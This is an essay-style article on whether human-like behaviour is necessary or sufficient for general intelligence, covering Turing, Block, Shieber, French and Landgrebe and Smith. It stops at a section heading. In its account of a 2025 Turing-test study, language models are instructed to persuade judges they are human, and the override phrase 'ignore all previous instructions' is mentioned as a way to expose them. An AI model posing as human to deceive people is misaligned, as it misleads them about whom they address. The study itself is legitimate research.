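# Human-like behaviour and general intelligence: necessary, sufficient or neither

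## What it means for human-like behaviour to be necessary or sufficient

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. People are the standard example. A machine with the same ability would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of AGI differ in how much they rely on comparison with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition does not mention the brain, but requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones.

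The difference between those definitions raises two questions. The first is whether a generally intelligent system must behave like a person. If so, human-like behaviour is necessary for general intelligence. The second is whether behaving like a person is enough to show that a system is generally intelligent. If so, human-like behaviour is sufficient. The answers are independent, so human-like behaviour could be necessary, sufficient, both or neither.

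General intelligence comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe it as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. (Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula in 2007.) They note that even the simplest goal-seeking system succeeds in some environment, but no finite system succeeds in all of them. Calling a system generally intelligent therefore requires choosing a cut-off. A very strict cut-off can exclude even people, and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people are not general intelligences. If so, people show human-like behaviour without having general intelligence, and the behaviour cannot be a sufficient sign of it. People do meet the definition in the opening sentence, which requires a wide range of tasks rather than every task.

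### Behaviour, process and performance

Writers on AI use "human-like" in at least two senses, and often slide from either of them to "human-level".

Human-like behaviour is outward conduct that resembles people's, including their characteristic errors, preferences and order of learning. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, give a testable version in which a system should match the answers people give, where they go wrong, how unsure they are and how widely their answers vary across a population. Human-like process means internal workings that resemble human cognition, whatever the outward conduct. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, use "emulation" for similarity in behaviour alone and "simulation" for similarity in both behaviour and mechanism.

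Human-level performance depends only on how well a system does. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring it by dividing general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half of the sample on each, whatever methods it uses.

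These three things don't always occur together. A study by Ying and colleagues shows how a system could perform well without behaving like a person. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, on topics such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility, and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the benchmark's "correct" answer 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A program that always returned the listed answer would outscore the average participant on all nine benchmarks, but it would not answer as people do. Bad labels explain some of that gap. For example, participants rated one remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the benchmark labelled it "unsupportive". Mathematics avoids that problem, and a system could still reach human accuracy there by methods no person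 uses.

For human-like behaviour without a human-like process, the usual reference is Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs with no genuine cognition behind them. The opposite failure, a human-like design with poor results, is familiar from cognitive architectures, which are programs that copy the organisation of human thought. ACT-R and Soar are the best-known ones. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, note that much of what this tradition knows about mechanisms rests on behavioural and neural data. Yet Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, list both programs among the grand projects that aimed at human-level intelligence and did not reach it. (Subasioglu and Subasioglu keep the word "human-like" for process alone, so two papers can use the same word and disagree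 about nothing.)

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats human-likeness as a set of bodily, mental and cultural criteria that sometimes conflict. Dietrich and colleagues add that people differ so much in memory, mental imagery and personality that a "typical" person may not exist. A claim that human-likeness is necessary therefore has to specify which trait it means. It is plainly false that every human trait is necessary, since nobody thinks a general intelligence must forget telephone numbers. The claim that at least one human trait is necessary is nearly empty, because any system that does well at the tasks people do well at will give the same right answers. The claims worth debating are about specific traits that good performance alone does not guarantee.

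### The two claims as a table

A feature is necessary if every generally intelligent system must have it. It is sufficient if its presence is enough to conclude that a system is generally intelligent. The table sorts systems by both questions.

| | Generally intelligent | Not generally intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | People | Empty, if human-like behaviour is sufficient |
| **Not human-like** | Empty, if human-like behaviour is necessary | Pocket calculators, chess programs |

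People and pocket calculators are easy to classify, and neither is relevant to the dispute. Chess programs are nearly as easy to classify. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) observes that beating the world's best players is no evidence of general intelligence, since a specialised method such as searching a tree of moves and replies is enough to do it.

The other two cells hold the possible counterexamples. One real system that is intelligent but not human-like would refute necessity, however many intelligent people there are, and one that is human-like but not intelligent would refute sufficiency. Cases that fit a claim support it much less strongly than a counterexample refutes it, particularly when they are all of one kind. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls human intelligence "a sample of one". Chilson and Schwitzgebel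 presume that apes have general intelligence too, but apes are so closely related to humans that including them hardly widens the sample.

The rule is easier to state than to apply to a contested system such as a language model. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time in a version of Turing's test. Judged by conversation alone, GPT-4.5 belongs in the human-like row. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that mixes superhuman skill with errors few people would make, which would put it in the row below.

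It is just as unsettled which systems belong in which column. Dietrich and colleagues thought it reasonably clear in 2024 that no AGI existed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already qualify. By Johnson's account, they require breadth across domains and real depth within them, and they compare the models with an individual person, who also makes mistakes and cannot do everything. The models improved a good deal between 2024 and 2026, but part of the disagreement is over where to draw the line. Depending on where the cut-offs for human-like behaviour and general intelligence are set, a language model can fall in any of the four cells. So anyone who offers one as a counterexample has to fix both cut-offs beforehand and not change them.

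### Three strengths of necessity

"General intelligence must be human-like" can be a claim about what "general intelligence" means, about every possible system, or about the systems that engineers can build. Different evidence counts against each version of the claim.

If the claim that human-like behaviour is necessary for general intelligence is about what the term means, only a definition can make it true. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the philosopher Susan Schneider describes a "Standard View" on which AGI has to be indistinguishable in behaviour from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. On that usage, a very capable machine that does not behave like a human is not an AGI, and no experiment could show otherwise. But the claim then has no bearing on what such a machine could do, which might include running a laboratory or a company.

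*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that whether human-like outcomes need human-like processes is an open empirical question, which a definition should not settle. The same reasoning applies to behaviour, and to definitions that treat human ways of thinking as irrelevant from the start. Burnell and colleagues mostly avoid deciding the question either way. They score what a system accomplishes without prescribing a mechanism, and they think some aspects of human cognition probably do not matter for machines. But their ten faculties come from research on people, so the scores would miss broad abilities of some quite different kind.

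Necessity is far more interesting as a claim about every possible system. The definition of general intelligence then doesn't mention humans, and an argument has to show that anything meeting it must still have the human trait. Bakshi says a candidate requirement must be met by "any general intelligence, not merely by human intelligence contingently". In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson apply the same test to findings from cognitive science. They see little use in a finding about what humans do until someone explains why all intelligent systems should do it, because some features of human thought may be historical accidents. They expect AI to resemble human intelligence in certain fundamental respects, but not in all.

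Establishing a claim of this kind takes a proof or an argument from what the tasks require, and observing people is not enough. Refuting it is easier, because a counterexample only has to be possible and need not have been built. The debate then tends to shift to whether the imagined system is possible.

The claim about what engineers can build is more modest. It holds that an unhuman general intelligence could perhaps exist, but that nobody will manage to make one, because people are the only working model available to copy. Only a working machine could refute this claim, not a thought experiment. The claim could also be true of one decade's methods and false of the next. Much of what sounds like support for it supports only a weaker claim. Serpico and Frixione describe the position of Franklin and colleagues, who hold that copying biological minds is a valuable strategy because those minds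 are the only examples of robust, flexible control. Franklin and colleagues also grant that a design with no biological inspiration may succeed, so their position is advice about where to look first, which is much weaker than a claim of necessity.

If a trait is necessary for every possible system, it is necessary for every buildable one, but the converse does not hold. A working machine that was generally intelligent and lacked the trait would refute both claims. It would not refute the claim about the word, because a defender of that claim could refuse to call the machine generally intelligent.

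### Signs, causes and the developmental argument

"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. It could mean that human-like behaviour is enough evidence to conclude that a system is generally intelligent, or that some way of building the system, such as copying human development, is enough to produce general intelligence.

IQ tests illustrate the difference between a sign of intelligence and a way to produce it. Among people, a high score may go along with wider abilities, so it has some value as a sign of them. Current language models score above the human average, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, because the correlation holds at best within one species. Training a person or a machine on test items also wouldn't produce the wider abilities that the score is supposed to indicate.

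Serpico and Frixione mention researchers who want to reproduce the learning abilities of infants, or the path that evolution took. If training of that sort produced a system with general intelligence, the method would have succeeded even if the system did not behave like a human.

Training of this kind is a developmental route: a course of training modelled on how a child or young animal matures and learns. Developmental robotics is the field that has gone furthest in this direction. According to Dietrich and colleagues, its robots go through developmental processes drawn from what psychologists know about humans and other animals, including the growth of motivation and "learning how to learn". An argument from such work to a conclusion about general intelligence needs three links, and people often run them together:

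1. A developmental route produces human-like behaviour.
2. Only a developmental route produces that behaviour.
3. General intelligence requires that behaviour.

Each link needs its own evidence. Take the shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than surface texture, which is strong in people. Suppose a network trained on a child-like sequence of images acquires the bias, and an otherwise identical network trained on the same images in random order does not. The comparison is good evidence that the child-like order produced the bias in that network. It does not show whether different images, a larger network or some direct correction would have worked as well, and a single network that acquired the bias in one of those ways would refute the claim that only child-like training produces it. Neither experiment tests whether a generally intelligent system needs a shape bias.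 To find out, researchers would have to look for broadly capable systems that lack it, or give the kind of reason that Wang and colleagues ask for.

If only a developmental route produces human-like behaviour, and general intelligence requires that behaviour, then general intelligence requires a developmental route. This deduction doesn't use the finding that a developmental route does produce the behaviour, although that is the claim a training experiment can support most directly. Together, the three claims imply that a machine raised like a child will behave like a person, but not that it will be generally intelligent. That conclusion also requires the claim that anything that behaves like a person is generally intelligent.

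## Is acting like a person enough to show intelligence?

The best-known argument that human-like behaviour is a sufficient sign of intelligence comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who helped to found computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

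Most later versions of Turing's imitation game replace the man and the woman with a machine and a person who both claim to be human. The players type their answers so that looks and voice don't count, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator can raise almost any subject, and so would soon identify a program that could only play chess.

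Turing also raised an objection to his own test. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection very strong, but he answered that if a machine can nevertheless play the game well, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

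That answer makes the test a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one. Similarly, a candidate who passes an exam set in Danish knows the subject, but one who fails may know it and not know Danish. A machine that fails Turing's test may be unintelligent, or it may think in a way that doesn't seem human. The test therefore cannot show that a general intelligence has to behave like a person, and Turing didn't claim that it could.

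The claim he did make still needs support. He argued that if people can't tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. But the machine's internal workings, which the interrogator can't examine, might provide those grounds.

### Block's table of replies

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that acting like a person is not enough to show intelligence. He first took the human judge out of the behavioural definition of intelligence, because judges are easy to fool. His example was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program looks for key words and returns a stock reply, so a remark about the user's father might get "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Judges can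 also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style.

Block therefore offered Turing's defenders a stronger definition. Conversational intelligence, on this version, is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks whatever. He chose the word "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might prefer to act stupid. He then described a machine that meets the definition:

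1. Fix the length of the test at one hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as one particular person would, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge types again, the machine finds those that open with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.
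4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type during the hour, which is the capacity that the definition asks for.
5. But it does nothing except look things up. In Block's words it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

If that verdict is right, no amount of sensible conversation proves intelligence by itself, because how a system produces its replies also matters. Block's argument rules out only one kind of process, and he thought non-human processes could produce intelligence. He imagined Martians who trade with people and write for human journals but whose minds work on different principles, and he thought it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

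It is harder to say what the machine lacks. One answer is that its cleverness belongs to its programmers. If it prints a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. A machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, much as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. But Block also held that the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it without programmers. He said it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he could not say much about what that richness is. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine has no intelligence but argued that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this.

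Block and Turing were also discussing something more basic than general intelligence. Block used "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all. General intelligence requires learning and good performance across many unfamiliar tasks, and the table fails that requirement fairly plainly. Its programmers foresaw every input it will receive, and it never learns anything. It has nothing left to print when the hour is up, so a longer test would expose it.

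### The size of the table

Even an hour is far more than such a machine could manage. If the judge types 500 characters in all, or about 100 words, on a keyboard with 30 symbols, there are 30^500 possible inputs, or about 10^739. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom were replaced by another universe of atoms, and so on until there were nine layers in all, the total would be about 10^720 atoms, too few to give each input one atom.

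Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, and a judge might type mostly English. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^500, or 10^150, plausible inputs of 500 characters. That is almost 600 orders of magnitude fewer, but still about 10^70 inputs for every atom in the observable universe.

Block had made a similar calculation. He supposed that 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words exist and that an hour's test would use 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He replied that the machine doesn't have to be feasible, because his target was a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if anything that could possibly exist satisfies it without being intelligent. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that the whole table could fit inside a head.

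The reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence based on conversation. It is much weaker against the claim that conversation is evidence of intelligence in machines people can build, because conversation could be a reliable sign for every real machine and still fail for an imaginary one.

### What Shieber's reply establishes

Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He granted that Block's machine is logically possible, but argued that a judge could still rule it out with near certainty in a short conversation.

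He first had to show that doing well on some questions is evidence of a capacity to answer the others, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce a sensible conversation by luck. Suppose that a machine counts as having the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge draws *k* sequences at random, and the machine does well on 75% of them. A machine without the capacity would do this well with a probability of at most about e^(−k/16), which is roughly 1 in 500 for 100 draws and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

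A machine that computes its replies can use the same program however long the conversation lasts, but a lookup table needs a separate entry for every input it might receive. Each further bit of information from the judge doubles the number of entries, so a store of *N* bits runs out after about log₂ *N* bits of conversation. Shieber's most generous estimate of what the whole universe could store is 10^200 bits, enough for roughly 670 bits of conversation. At one bit per character, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A tighter limit from physics, based on the surface area of a region instead of its volume, allows 10^120 bits, enough for about 400 characters. Shieber's later post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), lowers the limit to a few seconds by also accounting for how much information can travel through space and time.

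The same arithmetic applies to LLaMA-3.1-405B, a real language model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A table of that size would only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters of English, or eight or nine words, so the model does not use Block's table to hold a conversation.

This result is real but narrow. Shieber wrote that he had shown only that Block's argument against the test's sufficiency for intelligence fails, not that the test is sufficient. To conclude that a machine is intelligent because it is not a lookup table, he needs the further premise that any machine with the capacity to converse and without an enormous store is intelligent. Neither the statistics nor the physics supports that premise.

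Block had already described machines that cast doubt on it. One would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would sometimes make mistakes, but people also misread questions, get bored and ramble, so it might do as well as many of them. Another would calculate the movement of every particle in a person's body to predict what that person would type. Its program would not have to grow as the conversation went on. Block considered this machine arguably unintelligent. He said the same of a robot whose computer works out a person's responses from a theory of that person's psychology, though Shieber reports that Block later thought his claim about the robot went too far. Many readers will feel less sure about the particle machine than about the table, and that uncertainty shows how much the argument depends on the extra premise.

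The sampling argument also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that judges draw at random from everything they could say, and people don't talk that way. If judges keep to a few familiar subjects, a machine can do well by preparing for those, and its success is little evidence of how it would handle others. Shieber makes a related point about demonstrations. If the questioner knows which topics a program handles well and stays with them, the transcript looks convincing to everyone else but is worthless as evidence.

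Block and Shieber disagree less than they first appear to. Block held that intelligence depends partly on internal process. Shieber accepted this, and argued that behaviour, together with some physics, can rule out one such process, memorisation on an impossible scale.

### French's objection

Turing conceded that machines might think differently from people. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Robert French, develops this concession into a full objection. French imagined islanders who have only seen seagulls fly, and who decide that something can fly if nobody can distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail this test. It is good for identifying things that fly like seagulls, but it can't identify things that fly in other ways.

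French argued that a careful judge could always identify a machine that had not lived a human life, however well it reasoned. The judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Nobody has learned an answer, but people's reactions to the sound of the word follow a pattern because living in similar bodies and cultures has given them similar associations. People also recognise the word "butter" faster just after seeing "bread". A judge could collect such reactions from people beforehand and compare them with those of the human and the machine being tested. On French's account, the test therefore detects human experience rather than intelligence in general.

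French's argument is against treating the test as necessary. Shieber, who defends the test as a sufficient sign of intelligence, calls the case against necessity simple and uncontroversial. But French's argument also bears on sufficiency, and this matters more now than it did in 1990. He assumed that a machine would have to live like a person to pick up these associations. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of them. If a model gave human-like answers about Flugblogs, the most likely explanation would be that it had learned the associations from text. Such answers would be little evidence of whether it could learn an unfamiliar task.

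### A three-party test of language models

For decades no machine came close to passing the Turing test, so the argument about what a pass would mean was hypothetical. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the first system to pass a standard version of the test, and is the source of the 73% figure for GPT-4.5 that Johnson cites.

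The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds. In every round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained for analysis. The median round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

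The systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMA-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given the rules and some recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also received a persona to adopt. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human, which would be 50% if they were guessing.

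| System | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over a real person more often than chance would predict. LLaMA's result is less secure. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, and LLaMA won 49 of its 108 games among the undergraduates. A true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55% could easily produce that result, so it does not show that the students were unable to tell LLaMA from a person. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below chance among the undergraduates, but not in the Prolific group.

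At the bottom of the table, ELIZA, which matches key words, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write working programs and explain a proof. A test that ranked systems by intelligence would not give them similar scores. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. They were judging whether a witness fitted their idea of a chatbot, and a witness can fail to fit that idea because it is less capable.

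Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts mostly concerned writing style and the flow of the conversation. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for calling it human. Interrogators were best at exposing the machines when they said strange things or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few tried either. What they said was far from Shieber's random sample of everything a judge could say.

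### One model, two results

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of games without the persona and 73% with it. Training had fixed the model's parameters before the games began, so both sets of games tested the same model, with only the instructions changed.

The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model was instructed to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and full stops, and keep most replies under five words. It was also told that it lacked wide knowledge of the world and should not pretend to have it. So the model passed when it was instructed to show less of what it could do. Short replies probably also helped, since a witness who writes a few dozen words in five minutes gives an interrogator little to judge by.

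Jones and Bergen don't find this very puzzling. They point out that ELIZA's performance also came from its programmers, that developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions, and that adapting to instructions is part of what makes the models flexible. They are right that the persona does not invalidate the pass. A model that can keep up a character through an unplanned conversation has an ability that ELIZA lacks entirely.

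Still, the two results cannot both measure GPT-4.5's intelligence. It mostly lost without a persona, and adding a paragraph about slang and video games didn't change whether it was generally intelligent. In Block's terms, the model had the capacity to pass all along, and the persona gave it the disposition. Failing the test is therefore almost no evidence about general intelligence, as Turing's concession implies, while passing shows a capacity to imitate a certain kind of person in a short conversation.

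Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the machine's success, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That comparison makes the test harder, but it doesn't remove the effect of style. The real people were not choosing their style to match what interrogators look for, while the machine's persona was the best performer of five the experimenters had tried. Jones and Bergen themselves say the test measures "humanlikeness" and is not a direct test of intelligence.

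The result also comes from five-minute games with models available by early 2025, in which the interrogators were ordinary people who got no reward for a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and payment for accuracy. Of these changes, longer games would bring the experiment closest to Turing's argument, because the witness would have more chances to contradict itself and the interrogator would have time to move from small talk to something difficult. Longer games would also be better evidence of breadth, though researchers would still have to infer the machine's method.

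### Inferring the method from the result

Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at the same time, as Black in one game and White in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Nobody could discover his method from the record of either game, because a brilliant player would have produced the same record.

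Inferring intelligence from a conversation has the same structure. Intelligence would explain why a machine passes, but so might other things, and a pass supports intelligence only to the extent that it is the best explanation available. In the 1970s the philosophers James Moor and Douglas Stalker disagreed about exactly this. Moor thought a pass would be good evidence of thinking. Stalker replied that there was a better explanation, which was that the machine was following a computational procedure. Shieber, who recounts the exchange, doubts that anyone could rank "the machine is intelligent" against "the machine is looking up the replies" without assuming the answer. (Stalker's explanation also has a problem of its own, since a machine could be intelligent by following a procedure.)

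It helps to change the problem so that different methods would give different results. If Jones has to play one grandmaster alone, he has no moves to copy. If a conversation runs longer than a lookup table could cover, the table fails but a machine that works out its replies does not. If an experimenter removes the persona, the part of the performance that depended on it disappears. Each change rules out a method, and a system that survives many of them becomes harder to explain without crediting it with broad ability. Evidence of this kind would support Chen and colleagues' claim that general intelligence has already arrived better than a convincing conversation would.

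Elimination can only rule out methods that somebody has thought of. In Jones's case, the interrogator would not think to take away the second board without first suspecting that he was copying. This rarely matters with people, because they usually solve new problems in one of a few familiar ways. A machine can reach the same answer by a method that no person would use, and then, as with IQ tests, its success is a poor guide to what else it can do.

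## The case that general intelligence must be human-like

Some writers think a machine can't be broadly capable unless it behaves or works like a person. Others think that without such a likeness it wouldn't count as intelligent, however capable it was. They appeal to the meaning of "intelligence", the role of conversation, the need for a body and a childhood, or the kind of processing that thought requires. They also differ in how strong a necessity they claim.

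### The argument from meaning

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue in *What is intelligent life?* that "intelligence" is a label for a collection of separate traits that helped people's ancestors survive. Toolmaking, planning, speech and counting evolved at different times. They go together in people partly because children develop them together, so someone who speaks in complex sentences can very probably plan dinner too. But a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count. On this view, asking whether an animal or a machine is intelligent means asking whether it does things the way people do. Desmond and Haslam call intelligence "primarily a synonym for humanness" and think the search for AGI is misguided.

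Definitions of intelligence that don't refer to people can also go wrong. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, criticise one that equates intelligence with achieving complex goals in complex environments. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons, is intelligent by that definition, because reproduction is a complex goal and the compost heap where it reproduces is a complex environment. The obvious fix is to define intelligence by reference to people, the one clear example of it.

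This claim is about what the word means, so, like the Standard View that Schneider describes, it does not limit what a machine unlike humans could do. Desmond and Haslam come close to making this reply. They warn that people who apply human standards may miss the ways animals and machines succeed, a mistake that writers on AI call anthropocentric bias.

The worm is not a serious problem either. It does a few things in one kind of place, so a definition that requires good performance across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, excludes it without mentioning people. The point about separate traits also supports the opposing view, because if the traits occur separately outside our species, a machine that lacks one of them may still have the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly think that strange errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

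### The argument from dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith have a more ambitious argument, which concludes that AGI is impossible. In their 2019 paper it runs roughly as follows:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs can only implement mathematical models, so no program can converse as people do.
3. Anything that lacks this ability is not an AGI.
4. There can therefore be no AGI.

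They support the third step by pointing out that language is the main way in which people express their intellect, and that almost any job for an AGI would involve it. A robot that moves waste has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles insurance claims has to understand the letters it receives. Their standard requires the machine to hold a spoken conversation of any length, take the initiative as a person would, and see the other speaker's face and gestures. That speaker must never have to make a special effort because the partner is a machine.

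They argue that no machine could do this, for three reasons. What someone says depends on much more than the previous remark, so the standard models of random processes don't apply. Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no collection of them could be large enough to train on. People also leave much of what they mean unsaid, relying on a lifetime of experience that a transcript does not contain.

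Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% per round. Almost every player eventually loses nearly everything, even though the average across players keeps growing.

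Machine learning researchers estimate a system's future performance from its results on past data, assuming that future data will come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for people and their surroundings because they are non-ergodic, and that good results in training therefore don't guarantee good performance later.

The two claims in this argument differ in strength. The first, that a general intelligence must be able to converse, rests partly on how AGI is defined, since the 2019 paper describes it as a machine that mimics human intelligence, and partly on what would be useful to people. A machine that could do everything except talk would be inconvenient, but it is not obviously impossible. The second, that machines cannot converse, is meant to apply to every computer program, although in 2019 Landgrebe and Smith tied it to "our current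 mathematics".

### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, focuses on that qualification. He was answering a book in which Landgrebe and Smith expanded their argument. He objects that they consider only known kinds of mathematical model. To establish impossibility, they would have to show that no other kind could exist, and they don't try. He adds that the experts on complex systems whom they cite call such systems "algorithmic".

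That objection leaves room for AGI but gives no reason to expect it. Rapaport's other objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on a future discovery. He denies that a machine needs a perfect model of a person. People misunderstand each other, make poor predictions and crash their cars. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs by any method, from emulating it, which means following the same procedure, perhaps down to the same data structures. (Serpico and Frixione use the two words almost the other way round.) Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about emulation, while most AI researchers, by Rapaport's account, would settle for simulation.

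The same reply works against the argument from ergodicity. People also learn from a limited past that differs from their future, with no guarantee that they will cope with what comes next. If the lack of a guarantee ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a real brain isn't such a model either, and people can still hold conversations.

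Defenders of this view could answer that people cope because they interpret what they hear in light of their own intentions. That may be how people do it, but showing that nothing else works would take a further argument.

### What language models have done to the premise

In 2019, when the best-known talking machines were Siri and Alexa, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody had come close to emulating dialogue. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human when it was prompted to adopt a persona.

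That experiment falls well short of Landgrebe and Smith's standard, because the conversations were short and typed and the machine couldn't see anyone. But the three obstacles should have prevented convincing conversation there too. Even a short chat can go in far more directions than any collection of transcripts could cover, the judges could raise any subject, and they left as much unsaid as people usually do. The 2019 paper allowed that machines might master dialogue in "highly restricted contexts", but an open-ended chat with a stranger isn't one. So the obstacles don't prevent convincing conversation in general. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that machines will fail in long, face-to-face conversations, but they need to explain why the obstacles become insurmountable there.

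Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that the brain's behaviour as a whole is out of reach, though they now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, good at things like mostly correct syntax. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) had compared such partial emulation to a weather forecast. The comparison fits Rapaport's position at least as well as theirs, because a good forecast is enough for a sailor to decide whether to leave harbour, even though it doesn't reproduce the weather.

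Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that others cite as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models reportedly scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting its results in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith are right that such a score is poor evidence of general ability. But although memorised solutions inflate scores, some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs, so the audit doesn't show that the models were weaker than their scores suggested. It also has no bearing on live conversation, where there are no set answers to memorise.

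### The argument from the body

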